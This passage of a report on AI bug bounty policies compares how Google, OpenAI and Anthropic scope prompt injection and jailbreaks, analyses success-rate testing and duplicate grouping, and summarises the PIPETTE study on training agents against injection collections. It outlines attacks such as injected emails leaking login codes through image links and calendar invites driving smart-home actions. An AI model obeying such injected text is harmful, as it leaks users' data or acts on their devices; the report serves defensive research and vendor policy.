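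The researchers divided the AI-related text of those 48 policies into 422 passages and sorted them by theme. To check the method, two of them independently sorted the same 100 passages. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The table gives some of the researchers' counts of how often the policies placed each kind of flaw in or out of scope.

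| Kind of flaw | In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Authorisation | 8 | 0 |
| Model extraction (copying a private model) | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination (false statements by the model) | 1 | 6 |

Companies nearly always accept flaws that they describe by what the attacker gains, such as access to another customer's data. They disagree more about prompt injection and mostly exclude jailbreaks and false answers. These numbers are small, and some of the ten mentions that accept prompt injection come from policies that also require it to cause a particular harm.

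Piao and colleagues also recorded why companies exclude AI flaws. Eight wanted more evidence of impact, and seven said the model was behaving as expected. Skyscanner, a travel search company, called some issues "acceptable behavior from LLM models". Five cited trouble reproducing the behaviour, four considered the risk low, and two said they could not patch the flaw.

A programme can reasonably exclude hallucinations as "expected behaviour", because models make false statements even when nobody is attacking them. But that is a poor reason to exclude every injection, since some can expose email that customers expect to stay private.

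A policy that doesn't mention AI may still cover it. Cursor, which makes a programming assistant, had no AI-specific rules at the time of the study but had patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code. It was one of the study's 115 "silent" companies, 49 of which host their policies on bounty platforms. HackerOne and Bugcrowd have both added OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications to their report categories, so a hunter can select "Prompt Injection" even if the company's policy never mentions it. That makes the report easier to file but doesn't guarantee that the company will accept it.

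### Google's first rules and "abuse risk"

Google (2023) published its first criteria for AI reports on 26 October 2023. It accepted prompt injections that were invisible to the victim and changed her account or anything she owned. It also accepted injections into any tool whose response is used to make decisions that directly affect users. Extracting a system prompt qualified only if the prompt contained sensitive information. This rule is better than Microsoft's blanket exclusion because it covers a prompt that contains a password. Jailbreaks and false answers in the hunter's own session were out of scope.

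Another entry covered attackers who could reliably make a security control misclassify something. If Google sold an AI tool that analysed logs, an injection that stopped it from reporting would seem to qualify under both entries, for the decision and for the misclassification.

Google handled AI reports through a programme for what it calls abuse risks. Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, as of March 2025, define an abuse risk as a product feature that can cause unexpected damage when someone uses it in an unexpected way. Google says a vulnerability is a loophole that needs a fix, whereas an abuse risk is often inherent in the feature. Google usually wants to keep such a feature and protect it against large-scale misuse.

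One of Google's examples is a social app that lets people import their contacts to see which friends already use it. The feature is harmless unless somebody uses it to look up millions of numbers for a spam list, which a limit on lookups would prevent. Another example is a way to post, undetected, enough fake reviews on Google Maps to change a business's rating. A hunter can earn a reward for reporting the method, but not for only pointing out a business with suspicious ratings.

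This category suits prompt injection in one respect, since few vendors would stop an email assistant from reading strangers' mail. But both of Google's examples cause harm through volume, so a limit or a detection system can reduce it to a tolerable level. A single injected email that sends out a login code causes harm immediately, which a vendor would overlook if it treated injection only as large-scale misuse.

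Google paid $100 to $13,337 for abuse reports, depending on the attack's impact and probability. An attack rated high on both could earn the maximum, while one with high impact and low probability earned $1,337. Google considered an attack less probable if it required a victim's ID or earlier access to their device, and also considered whether the victim was likely to notice it. Indirect injection would tend to rate as probable by these criteria, since anyone can send an email and the recipient may never see the hidden text.

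### Google's reasons for excluding jailbreaks

In a review of the first year, Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, the company gave three reasons for keeping jailbreaks out of scope:

1. They typically affect only the user's own session, so their impact on users is hard to assess.
2. It is hard to tell when two jailbreaks are the same, and Google rewards only the first person to report a flaw.
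3. A model may have infinitely many jailbreaks, so preventing them all may be infeasible.

Only the first reason separates jailbreaks from indirect prompt injection. Attackers can also word an injection in endless ways, and two hunters can disagree about whether their injections are the same. Google can still reward an injection that sends out a victim's mail, because it can group the reports by the email feature and put a control there. A jailbreak that produces instructions for a weapon has no such feature to repair, because the harmful text is the model's own answer.

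Google excluded jailbreaks from its bounties without claiming that they were harmless. It planned to give selected researchers grants to study them, partly to learn how to rate them and recognise duplicates. Google also noted that many researchers had been finding jailbreaks despite the exclusion.

In that first year, Google received over 140 reports about its generative AI products and paid more than $50,000. About one in six reports led a product team to make a change, a rate similar to that across Google's bounties. This is modest evidence that handling AI reports wastes no more effort than handling other reports, at least under rules that exclude jailbreaks.

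### The October 2025 programme

Google launched a separate programme for AI reports on 6 October 2025. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* reports that Google staff admitted that the earlier scope "wasn't always clear" and that its handling of abuse issues had caused confusion. The new programme covers flaws in which interaction with a language model or other generative AI is integral, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*.

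The programme has eight categories, two with codes beginning with S and six with A, presumably for security and abuse. The amounts below are the highest base rewards for Google's flagship products, which include Search, the Gemini apps and Gmail. The amounts for context manipulation and the last row come from the aggregator Particle News, and the rest come from SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* and Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000*.

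| Category | What the attacker does | Highest base reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rogue actions | Changes a victim's account or data, with a clear security impact | $20,000 |
| Sensitive data exfiltration | Obtains a victim's information without her approval | $15,000 |
| Phishing enablement | Plants lasting web content that other users see on a Google-branded site, without a warning that a user wrote it | $5,000 |
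| Model theft | Extracts a model's parameters | $5,000 |
| Context manipulation | Makes a lasting change to a victim's AI environment | $5,000 |
| Access control bypass, unauthorised use, denial of service to other users | Uses features without permission, or stops others from using them | Less than $5,000 |

Bonuses for the quality and novelty of a report can raise the top reward to $30,000. In a second tier of products, which includes the developer tool AI Studio, a report of a rogue action can earn up to $15,000.

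Google's context manipulation category covers one case that Microsoft's table leaves open. A company that plants a recommendation of itself in the memory of a user's assistant makes a lasting change to that user's AI environment, so a hunter who showed how to do this to a Google assistant could cite this category. No category plainly covers an injection that changes a single decision affecting a user, which Google had accepted in 2023. Google's list of qualifying flaws is not exhaustive, so such a report might still succeed, but hunters have less reason to submit one.

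According to *How we’re securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025), Google had paid over $430,000 for AI reports by the time it announced the programme. Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* gives over $400,000 in rewards for a single event in Tokyo that April, where invited hunters filed just over 70 reports. If the total includes that event, most of the money went to invited hunters, and the public rules may have attracted much less work than the total suggests.

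### Whether Google excludes prompt injection

Press accounts of the new programme seem to contradict each other. SecurityWeek and Infosecurity Magazine reported that the programme excluded prompt injections, jailbreaks and alignment issues (cases where a model's behaviour departs from what its developer intended). TechRadar listed prompt injections among the vulnerabilities covered. According to the news site OODA Loop, Google's examples of qualifying flaws include an indirect injection that makes Google Home unlock a door and another that sends a summary of someone's email to the attacker.

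The accounts are consistent if Google excludes injections that change only what the model writes and rewards those that cause a listed harm. Google's explanation, quoted by SecurityWeek, supports this reading because it argues that a bounty is the wrong way to deal with "content-related issues". An injection that makes a chatbot insult its user is a content issue, while one that unlocks the user's door is a rogue action and one that sends out the user's email is data exfiltration.

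A bug hunter who gets Gemini to ignore its instructions in his own chat should therefore expect no reward. He could earn up to $20,000 if he puts similar text in a calendar invitation and it makes Gemini open somebody else's smart shutters, which researchers had already shown was possible.

Google asks people to report content issues through each product's feedback function. Kotsovinos and Flynn explain that this function records the model version and the user's context, which Google's safety staff need to diagnose the behaviour and retrain the model. This is a sensible way to collect training examples, but it gives professional bug hunters no financial reason to supply them.

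Google's public announcements show no change to these categories in 2026. Google was dealing instead with the number of reports that hunters now produce with AI. Its *Expanding Transparency* counts 15 times as many duplicate reports as in 2023. Help Net Security's *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty* (2026) reports that on 1 October 2026 Google stopped accepting product vulnerabilities in its open-source software bounty after a rise in automated submissions, most of them invalid.

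The open-source rules had covered flaws that substantially affect the confidentiality or integrity of users' data. Requiring serious harm evidently didn't keep out invalid reports. Anyone can generate a report that claims such harm, and someone at the vendor has to read it before rejecting it.

### OpenAI's two programmes

OpenAI used to exclude problems with its models from its bounty. In its 2024 rules on Bugcrowd, the company told hunters to report them through a feedback form and offered no reward. Piao and colleagues quote its explanation that such issues "are not standalone vulnerabilities that can be fixed directly".

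On 25 March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a Safety Bug Bounty alongside its existing Security Bug Bounty. The new programme accepts issues with a meaningful risk of abuse or harm "even if they don't meet the criteria for a security vulnerability". The first example it lists is third-party prompt injection, in which an attacker's text reliably takes over a victim's agent and makes it do something harmful or leak the victim's sensitive information.

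OpenAI may still regard a prompt injection as a vulnerability, because the phrase "even if" leaves room for attacks that meet both programmes' criteria. Staff from both programmes triage the reports and may transfer one to the other programme, depending on its scope and which team is responsible for the problem. OpenAI directs hunters to the Security programme if a flaw lets users reach data or features beyond their permissions. An injection that leaks another person's files could fit either programme.

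OpenAI requires the attack in a prompt injection report to work at least 50% of the time. According to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse with a new bug bounty*, the hunter must also show a design or implementation issue in a current product that an attacker could use to cause material harm. Any victim accounts must be test accounts that the hunter owns. If the test involves tools connected through MCP, the hunter must follow the tool suppliers' terms.

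The 50% condition lets OpenAI's engineers observe a reported attack for themselves. It also excludes attacks that might still be useful to an attacker, since someone who can email 10,000 people doesn't need half of the attempts to work.

OpenAI also requires that a clear set of steps could address the issue. It told hunters that the programme rewards "bug fixes" and cannot reward requests for general product improvements, ITPro reports. A hunter who reports a prompt injection can meet this condition by proposing a repair at the sink. For example, an engineer can make the agent ask the user before it sends a file to a new address, whereas stopping the model from obeying web pages would be a general improvement. OpenAI has in effect adopted Thacker's advice to look for the feature that a developer can change.

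The programme also covers harms that have little to do with injection, such as evading an account ban or getting an agent to take forbidden actions at scale on OpenAI's website. These resemble Google's abuse risks. The programme excludes jailbreaks, including ones that only make the model use rude language or repeat information that a search engine would find. OpenAI may still consider an unlisted flaw if it leads directly to user harm and has a specific remedy. It also runs private bounties for some kinds of harmful content, such as biological risks in ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, so it pays for some jailbreaks that its public programme excludes.

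### The difference in pay

Moving a report between OpenAI's programmes can greatly change its reward. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* put the Safety programme's top reward at $7,500, for a severe, consistently reproducible issue reported with clear recommendations for addressing it. OpenAI raised its Security rewards in November 2026. A critical flaw in a core product can now earn up to $30,000 and an exceptional one up to $100,000 before bonuses, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026).

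Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* gives the example of an exceptional flaw in ChatGPT that exposes users' messages. With bonuses for testing a recent feature, writing a good report and having a long record with the programme, the hunter could receive $171,925. A hunter who instead showed that a malicious web page could make ChatGPT's agent send out one user's messages would receive at most $7,500 under the March limit if OpenAI kept the report in the Safety programme.

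Some difference is reasonable, because a flaw in OpenAI's servers might expose millions of people's messages at once, while the web page affects victims one at a time. But an attacker can put the same text on many pages, and the agent's victim loses the same kind of private data. Hunters also usually earn less than the highest figures. Punto Informatico reports that before the increase, a team from Parameter Labs received only $5,000 for a flaw that let it read private chats.

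Google removed much of this problem by merging its abuse and security rewards for AI. According to SecurityWeek, a single panel reviews each report and pays the highest amount available under either category. Hunters don't have to argue that a finding is a vulnerability, because labelling it abuse would not reduce their reward.

### Anthropic and universal jailbreaks

Anthropic appears to be one of the few vendors that pay for jailbreaks. In the policy that Piao and colleagues examined in 2025, it sought reports of "model safety concerns" in Claude, and the researchers note that it had expanded its bounty to cover the safeguards around its models. They also quote a programme whose focus was "universal jailbreaks", meaning prompts that get past a model's refusals on many subjects. (The study seems to attribute that statement to Google, but it contradicts Google's rules and fits Anthropic's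 programme much better.)

Limiting rewards to universal jailbreaks answers part of Google's case for excluding all jailbreaks. The vendor can measure a prompt's severity by testing it against a fixed set of forbidden questions, without relying on harm to another user. It should also receive fewer submissions, since a prompt that works on one question often fails on the next. It will still have to decide whether two prompts use the same trick, and fixing one jailbreak won't prevent the next. A company that wants to improve its safeguards may find the examples worth buying anyway, but a shop whose chatbot runs on another company's model has much less use for them.

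### What each choice encourages

An exclusion by name is easy to apply and at least saves hunters from wasting their time. Seven companies in the study refused AI reports entirely. Tripadvisor was the earliest, excluding its AI product in December 2018, and the bank Nubank described its exclusion as temporary. A small security team may need a few months before it can handle reports about a new chatbot.

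Over time, the vendor will miss flaws it wants to know about. An inexperienced hunter who finds an injection that unlocks a door may read "prompt injection is out of scope" and not report it, while an experienced one will leave out the words "prompt injection" and report unauthorised control of a lock. The exclusion then favours people who know how to title a report, whatever the quality of their findings. Hunters who expect no payment may also publish immediately, since they have no reward to lose.

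Accepting injection reports only with a stated harm encourages hunters to finish the attack, which gives the vendor a sink to repair. But it also encourages them to wait, so a hunter who gets an assistant to follow instructions from a web page may keep quiet until the vendor adds an email tool. Hunters will also look hardest for the harms at the top of the reward table. Google's current amounts give them good reason to look for leaks and rogue actions, but little reason to test whether hidden text can mislead an assistant that ranks job applicants.

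A separate track brings in reports that a security programme would close, such as ways to evade bans. Its main disadvantage is that hunters and triagers argue about which track a report belongs to, especially when one pays much more than the other. The separate track needn't pay less. Piao and colleagues found 33 programmes with public reward information for AI flaws. Twenty used the same prices for AI and other flaws. Of the 13 with separate prices, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most traditional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less.

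For most vendors, the best choice is probably to require a stated harm and pay from a single table, as Google now does, but with a wider list of harms. The case for this rests mainly on the incentives, because no vendor has published a comparison of the reports it received under different wordings, and Piao and colleagues leave the effect of policy design to future research.

### A specimen clause

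A vendor could adapt the following:

> We reward reports in which an attacker's text causes one of our AI features to do any of the following without the informed approval of the person affected:
>
> 1. disclose data the attacker is not entitled to read;
> 2. change another person's data or settings, send a message or make a payment in their name, or operate their device;
> 3. store something that affects another person's later sessions;
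> 4. withhold or reverse an alert or decision that we sell the feature to provide.
>
> Test only with accounts and devices you own. Show the harm, and name the feature involved if you can identify it. We pay according to the harm, using the same reward table as for other flaws, whether or not you call the attack prompt injection.
>
> We do not reward reports that show only that a model followed an instruction, revealed its system prompt or produced prohibited content in your own session. Please use the feedback button for these.

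The fourth item restores the kind of decision that Google accepted in 2023, and would cover an AI log analysis tool that an intruder can stop from raising alerts. It may not cover a contract summary that leaves out a penalty clause, because the vendor of a general assistant could argue that a summary is neither an alert nor a decision.

The term "informed approval" will also cause disputes in cases like Tenable's attack on Copilot Chat, where the user approved a command that the attacker had explained to her. The vendor can avoid some of these disputes by stating which approval boxes count and what they must show.

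The clause also doesn't settle whether an attack is in scope when the victim pastes the attacker's text into the assistant, perhaps because a forum post promised better results. The attacker wrote the text, so the clause seems to cover it, but a vendor that refuses self-XSS would probably want to refuse this too. Reprompt is a stronger case for payment because the victim only clicked a link.

System prompts raise a smaller difficulty. A password in a system prompt is plainly data that the attacker isn't entitled to read, so it falls under the first item. The vendor may feel the same about the name of an unreleased product, or about the whole prompt, even though the last paragraph says the vendor won't pay for the whole prompt. Google's 2023 test of whether the prompt contains sensitive information would help, but someone still has to decide what is sensitive.

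The clause doesn't set a minimum success rate either, so a hunter whose attack worked twice in ten attempts couldn't tell from it whether to report the attack.

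## Reproducing reports, counting duplicates and paying for them

A hunter whose attack worked twice in ten attempts has shown that it can work, but its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3% to 56%. If the true rate is 20%, a triager who tries the same text three times has about an even chance of seeing it fail every time, and may then close the report as not reproducible.

### Why the same prompt works once and then fails

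Most products pick each token of an answer partly at random from the ones the model rates as likely, so a small difference early on can change the rest. An assistant that begins with "Here is your summary" may go on to add the attacker's image, but it probably won't if it begins with a warning about a suspicious email.

Google said it had trouble reproducing reports in the first year of its AI bounty. The same input may not reliably produce the same response, even when the model and its settings haven't changed, and often something has changed. Closely related models respond differently, and Google tunes them differently for different uses and over time, so a flaw can disappear and come back. Attacks that take several messages are even harder to repeat. Even with a well-written report and a clear video, Google's staff sometimes couldn't tell whether they were doing something wrong, the report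 was mistaken, or the attack worked about once in a hundred tries and they had to keep trying.

Repeating the attack helps only if the earlier attempts failed by chance. If Google has retuned the model since the hunter made his video, a thousand attempts may fail, so the triager needs to know which version the hunter used and when. With an email assistant, the other messages in the inbox matter too, because the model may read them alongside the attacker's text.

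In *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty*, a blog post for security teams, Pan proposes that programmes ask hunters at the start for the prompt, the model version and settings, the tools the agent had, a record of at least one complete success, and the success rate over 20 or more attempts. The triager could then check a claim such as 12 successes in 50 instead of giving up after one failed attempt. The check still needs some tolerance, because 12 in 50 is consistent with a true rate of anything from about 13% to 38%. A triager who gets eight in 50 hasn't contradicted the hunter.

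### How many tries are enough

Suppose an attack succeeds with probability *p* on each try, and that one try doesn't affect the next. The chance that *n* tries all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing at least one success is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

For Google's once-in-a-hundred attack, *p* is 0.01. A triager who tries it ten times has about a 10% chance of seeing it work, and 100 tries give only a 63% chance. To reach 95%, he needs 299 tries. If each try takes two minutes to reset the test inbox, open a new chat and ask for a summary, he will spend about ten hours on one report.

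If all 299 tries fail, he can say with reasonable confidence that the attack, as he ran it, works less than 1% of the time, but he hasn't shown that the report is false. More reliable attacks take far fewer tries to test. Thirty-six are enough for an attack that works 8% of the time, and five for one that works half the time.

Such rates are high enough for an attacker who sends the same email to thousands of people. In Pan's example, an agent handles a million tool calls a day, so an 8% success rate would mean 80,000 unauthorised transfers. That figure is much too high for any realistic attack, because it assumes that every call is exposed to an injected instruction, but even a thousandth of it would be 80 transfers a day.

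### Testing a 50% condition

OpenAI doesn't say how many trials its 50% condition for prompt injection requires, though the number can greatly affect an attack's chance of passing. The table shows how often attacks with different true success rates would pass if the condition means success in at least half the trials.

| True success rate | Passes with 10 trials | Passes with 20 trials | Passes with 100 trials |
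|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 15% | 5% | Almost never |
| 40% | 37% | 24% | 3% |
| 50% | 62% | 59% | 54% |
| 60% | 83% | 87% | 98% |

With ten trials, an attack with a true success rate of 60% should pass but will fail about one time in six, and an attack with a true rate of 30% will wrongly pass about one time in seven. Running twenty trials prevents most of the wrong passes but only slightly reduces the wrong failures. Very short tests are nearly useless, because an attack with a 30% rate succeeds at least once in two tries 51% of the time.

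A hunter can also run the test more than once. If an attack works 30% of the time and he makes five batches of ten attempts, he has a better than even chance that at least one batch will pass, and he can send OpenAI the video of that one. He needn't be dishonest to do this, since people naturally stop when they get a good result. A programme can prevent it by fixing the number of trials in advance and asking for a record of every attempt, or by running the trials itself.

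The success rate should apply to the text the hunter submits. The hunter may have tried 200 wordings before finding one that works nine times in ten, but an attacker would send only that one.

Pan would also pay more for attacks that succeed more often. That seems reasonable for an attack with no other measure of severity, but the success rate is measured on one wording and one version of the model. If the assistant will load an image from any server, someone else may find a more successful wording the next day. The rate is more useful for deciding how soon to act than for deciding whether there is a flaw.

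### Testing the sink separately

A triager can often avoid most of these trials by testing the sink without the injection. For the image leak, he can directly ask the assistant to display an image from a server he controls, with a made-up code in the image's address. The assistant will probably do so nearly every time, because its own user is asking. If the code reaches his server, the sink is open, and one recorded success from the hunter is good evidence that a stranger's email can reach the sink.

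This shortcut can mislead when a product treats the user's request differently from text in an email. An assistant that opens only addresses supplied by the user would open the triager's address but not the attacker's. An engineer would then have to insert the attacker's address into the model's output and see how the rest of the product handles it.

The AI log analyst has no separate sink to test, so the triager has to compare how often it misses attacks with and without the injection. Suppose it misses 5% of planted attacks when the logs contain ordinary usernames and 40% when they contain the hunter's injected one. The injection clearly works, though it would probably fail a 50% test. If the analyst also missed 40% with ordinary usernames, the hunter would have shown only that the product is poor.

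### When two reports describe the same flaw

Programmes pay only the first person to report a flaw, so they need a way to tell whether a later report describes the same flaw. Thacker says programmes merge different flaws because the reports share the words "prompt injection", and asks bounty platforms to teach their programme managers the difference. Vendors, by contrast, worry that a hunter who has been paid for one malicious email will change a sentence in it and ask for a second reward.

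A rule that excludes known issues can cause the same trouble. Google (2023) said in its first AI criteria that issues it already knew about would earn no reward. That is fair if Google's engineers are already working on a particular leak. But a vendor that counted prompt injection in general as a known issue would never have to pay for a report of it.

One option is to group reports by prompt technique, meaning the way the text persuades the model. A triager can do this from the reports alone, without knowing how the product works. But this grouping would merge Thacker's three leaks, although each needs its own repair, because his example emails all put their instructions under the heading "Notes for AI" and differ mainly in what they ask the assistant to do. It would also count a single image leak as several flaws if one hunter disguised his instructions as notes and another claimed that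 the user's task was already finished.

Grouping by sink gets both cases right. A triager can usually identify the sink from a good report, and hunters can predict the result before they submit. But one sink may contain more than one flaw. EchoLeak, for example, relied on gaps in both Copilot's link filter and its list of approved domains. If two hunters had each reported one of those gaps, grouping by sink would have made the second report a duplicate, and Microsoft might have fixed only the first gap.

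Grouping reports by fix avoids that mistake. The triager asks whether the fix for the earlier report would also stop the later attack, even if the model obeys the attacker's text. If it wouldn't, the later report is not a duplicate. This is close to the CVE Program's test of whether flaws can be fixed independently.

The drawback is that the vendor chooses the repair, often weeks after the reports arrive, and may make a smaller one than it planned. A sensible compromise is to group reports by sink at triage and correct the grouping later. When the vendor ships a repair, it tells everyone whose report it closed as a duplicate, and anyone whose attack still works gets paid.

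Grouping reports by repair also makes retraining expensive. If a vendor only trains the model to resist the reported wording, another wording will get past it and count as a new flaw, so the vendor would have to keep paying until it closed the sink. That is a good incentive for the maker of an email assistant, but it is unfair to the maker of the log analyst, because the log analyst has no sink to close. Its maker would do better to pay for the first demonstration and afterwards only for techniques it hasn't seen.

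### A worked payment example

SecurityWeek reports that Google's highest base reward for stealing sensitive data is $15,000 for flagship and standard products. Suppose hunters report all three leaks from Thacker's email assistant, and each leak would earn the full amount by itself. Then suppose hunters report five differently worded emails that all leak data through the same image feature.

| What counts as one flaw | Three leaks | Five rewordings, one sink |
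|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection in general | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| Each prompt technique | $15,000 | $15,000 to $75,000 |
| Each sink | $45,000 | $15,000 |
| Each repair | $45,000, or $15,000 if one redesign closes all three | $15,000 if the vendor closes the sink |

These sums are illustrative. They ignore bonuses and assume the maximum each time, and they don't predict how Google's panel would group the reports.

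When a vendor pays for prompt techniques, the total depends on how many the triager sees in the five emails. The vendor pays once if he thinks they all use the same technique, but $75,000 if he sees five, even though the reports lead to a single repair.

Treating injection in general as the flaw gives a sensible total for the five rewordings but a bad one for the three leaks. If three hunters each found a different leak, the first to report would receive $15,000 and the others nothing, although all three had told the vendor something it needed to know. A hunter who found all three would earn the most by reporting one, waiting for the vendor to announce a repair, and then reporting the next, which would leave the other two leaks open in the meantime.

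Paying for each sink gives that hunter a reason to report everything at once and to keep looking for more ways out of the assistant after finding the first. A developer would otherwise have to do that search.

### The PIPETTE study

A large collection of successful attacks can still teach a vendor very little. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training agents on such collections. The researchers began with two published attack tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, which learn to write injections by trial and error. Each tool attacked an unprotected model on 560 simulated tasks, each pairing a user's request with an attacker's goal, and the researchers kept every injection that worked.

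They then retrained the model on each collection in two ways. Reinforcement learning rewarded it for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's, and supervised fine-tuning taught it to copy what it had done when no injection was present. They repeated the whole procedure with a second model. Finally, they attacked the retrained models on 40 different tasks from AgentDojo, using three methods that hadn't appeared in training. Two of these methods could rewrite their text over about 250 attempts per task.

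PISmith produced more successful texts than RL-Hammer against both models, with 7,132 to 4,282 against Qwen3-4B and 1,783 to 1,671 against the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives the number of tasks, out of 40, on which the most successful of the three methods hijacked the retrained model. The last column is for the researchers' own attack tool, part of their PIPETTE system.

| Model and training | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
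|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 | 8 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuning | 6 | 5 | 1 |
| Llama, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 | 4 |
| Llama, fine-tuning | 6 | 8 | 2 |

PISmith's larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four tests, but only the first gap is big, and differences of one or two tasks could easily be chance. The researchers also chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the unprotected Qwen model, so the numbers don't estimate how often attacks would succeed in general.

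PIPETTE's tool collected the most texts, 8,299 against Qwen3-4B and 2,112 against Llama, and gave the best defence every time, so the study doesn't show that bigger collections are worse, either. Unlike the others, this tool earns an extra reward when a successful attack uses a technique it hasn't already found.

The researchers think PISmith and RL-Hammer kept rewording a few techniques. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these measure differences in the text. The RL-Hammer paper had already reported that the tool could satisfy such a measure by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant words.

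To compare techniques rather than wording, He and colleagues had a language model describe how each text redirected the agent, leaving out details such as account numbers. They sorted the descriptions into 32 basic techniques, then had another model score from 0 to 1 how well those techniques explained attacks from outside the collection. For Qwen3-4B, PIPETTE's score reached about 0.60. RL-Hammer's levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stalled or fell after the early rounds. Nobody has checked this scoring against human judgement, and the researchers don't claim that narrow coverage is the only cause of the weaker defences.

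A bounty programme could use this method to group reports by technique, but it would have to make some of the same arbitrary choices, such as the number of techniques. The researchers chose 32 after also considering 16 and 64. Hunters would dispute that number if their rewards depended on it.

PISmith also broke more of the practice tasks with Qwen3-4B, 385 of 560 against RL-Hammer's 187. A company that counted the different harms an attacker can cause, which is closer to counting sinks, would therefore have picked the same tool as one that counted texts, and still the wrong one for training. The case for grouping an email assistant's leaks by sink still holds, because its developer can close a sink without retraining anything. A company that trains models gets more from a technique that is new to its model. Pan suggests paying five to ten times as much for a new kind of attack as for a known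 one, which would suit that company much better than the assistant's developer.

Paying for each successful text would suit neither. Paying $15,000 for each of the 7,132 texts that PISmith wrote against one small model would cost about $107 million. By comparison, HackerOne (2026) reports that its customers' programmes paid $89.1 million for all kinds of flaws in the year to June 2026.

Vendors often tell customers that their agent withstood thousands of attacks. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* advises customers to ask how many distinct techniques the testing covered and how the agent did against an attacker allowed hundreds of attempts. The second question is worth asking even about PIPETTE. The complete system cut the average success rate of ready-made attacks on two small models to below half a percent, but one method that kept rewriting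 its text still hijacked a larger model, GPT-OSS-20B, on four of the 40 tasks.

### How many reports arrive

Public figures for bounty reports mostly count valid ones. HackerOne's total was about 84,900 in the year to June 2025 and 92,194 in the following year, a rise of about 9%. AI reports grew much faster at first. HackerOne's *Hacker-Powered Security Report* (2025) put the one-year rise at 210% for all valid AI reports and 540% for prompt injection.

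These percentages don't show that AI products were getting less secure. The number of programmes that had AI in scope or had received a valid AI report grew by 270% in the same year, faster than the number of valid AI reports, so the average number of these reports per programme fell. Growth in reports may also have nearly stopped since. The 2026 edition gives a rise of 222% over two years, which leaves only about 4% for the second year if HackerOne counted both years in the same way.

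Like OWASP's incident counts, the figures for particular flaws depend on which label someone chose. The 2026 edition highlights a 557% rise over two years in system prompt leakage, which Microsoft doesn't accept as a vulnerability. According to Pan, OWASP first included that category in the 2025 version of its list, so some of the rise may come from the new label.

Triagers also have to read the reports that turn out to be invalid. HackerOne leaves these out of its totals but says there are many. It found that 49% of the reports submitted by "hackbots", programs that look for flaws with little human help, were valid.

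The number of valid reports still open also more than doubled between 2024 and 2026, although the average time to resolve one fell from 135 days to 62. Other hunters can unknowingly duplicate a report while it remains open. In a survey of 111 security leaders, HackerOne found that validating a critical finding took 30 hours on average. HackerOne sells services for validating and fixing flaws, so it has a commercial interest in drawing attention to the backlog, but Google's count of 15 times as many duplicates as in 2023 is consistent with a growing backlog.

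### Reports written with AI

ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026), a notice from Thailand's computer emergency team, explains that Google cut its standard Chrome rewards because AI tools had made it easy to produce detailed reports of little value. Google now wants concise reports with a proof that its staff can reproduce, and gives extra consideration to those that suggest a fix. The Internet Bug Bounty, a programme for widely used open-source software, temporarily stopped taking reports.

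A long, careful report is no longer evidence that its author did the work, but AI-written prose isn't evidence that a report is false either. In HackerOne's 2025 survey, 69% of hunters who answered a question about their use of AI said they used it to write reports.

False reports of prompt injection are especially hard to rule out. If someone invents a cross-site scripting flaw, the triager can usually follow the steps once and see that no script runs. But an invented injection looks the same as a real one that works once in a hundred tries, and the triager could spend ten hours failing to tell them apart. Requiring injections to work at least 50% of the time spares the triager that work, but it also excludes real attacks with lower success rates.

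A vendor could instead give each hunter a test mailbox that he can send email to but cannot open. One message in it would contain a random code, and a script would ask the assistant for a summary every two minutes. A hunter who quoted the code would prove the leak, however rarely his attack worked, and the 299 tries would run overnight without a triager. For the log analyst, the vendor could plant a simulated break-in on each run and count how often the alert did not appear.

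## Disclosing the flaw and recording it in public catalogues

When a bug hunter proves that a stranger's email can make an assistant leak a login code, attackers can use the same proof to steal one. This is the main reason for coordinated disclosure, in which researchers tell the vendor about a flaw before publishing it. Researchers often set a deadline so that a vendor can't keep a flaw secret by never fixing it. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives vendors 90 days.

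Private disclosure to a vendor works if there is something to repair and the researcher knows who can repair it. With a technique, neither may be true. For example, companies that plant recommendations in assistants' memories do it through links, and Microsoft's *That helpful “Summarize with AI” button?* lists the link formats for Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok. Anyone who discovered this method would have to tell five vendors, and each could answer that letting a link fill in a question is a feature. Meanwhile, users could protect themselves by deleting anything odd from their assistant's memory, but only if somebody told them to check it.

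### Bargury's case against calling injections fixed

Michael Bargury thinks most successful prompt injections should not be disclosed privately. In his April 2025 post on mbgsec, he points out that security teams at rival companies routinely share what they know about attacks. Vendors' disclosure programmes instead ask researchers to report injections privately, which implies that publishing one is irresponsible. Bargury accepts that these programmes help when a vendor can fix the flaw, but says nobody can fix prompt injection.

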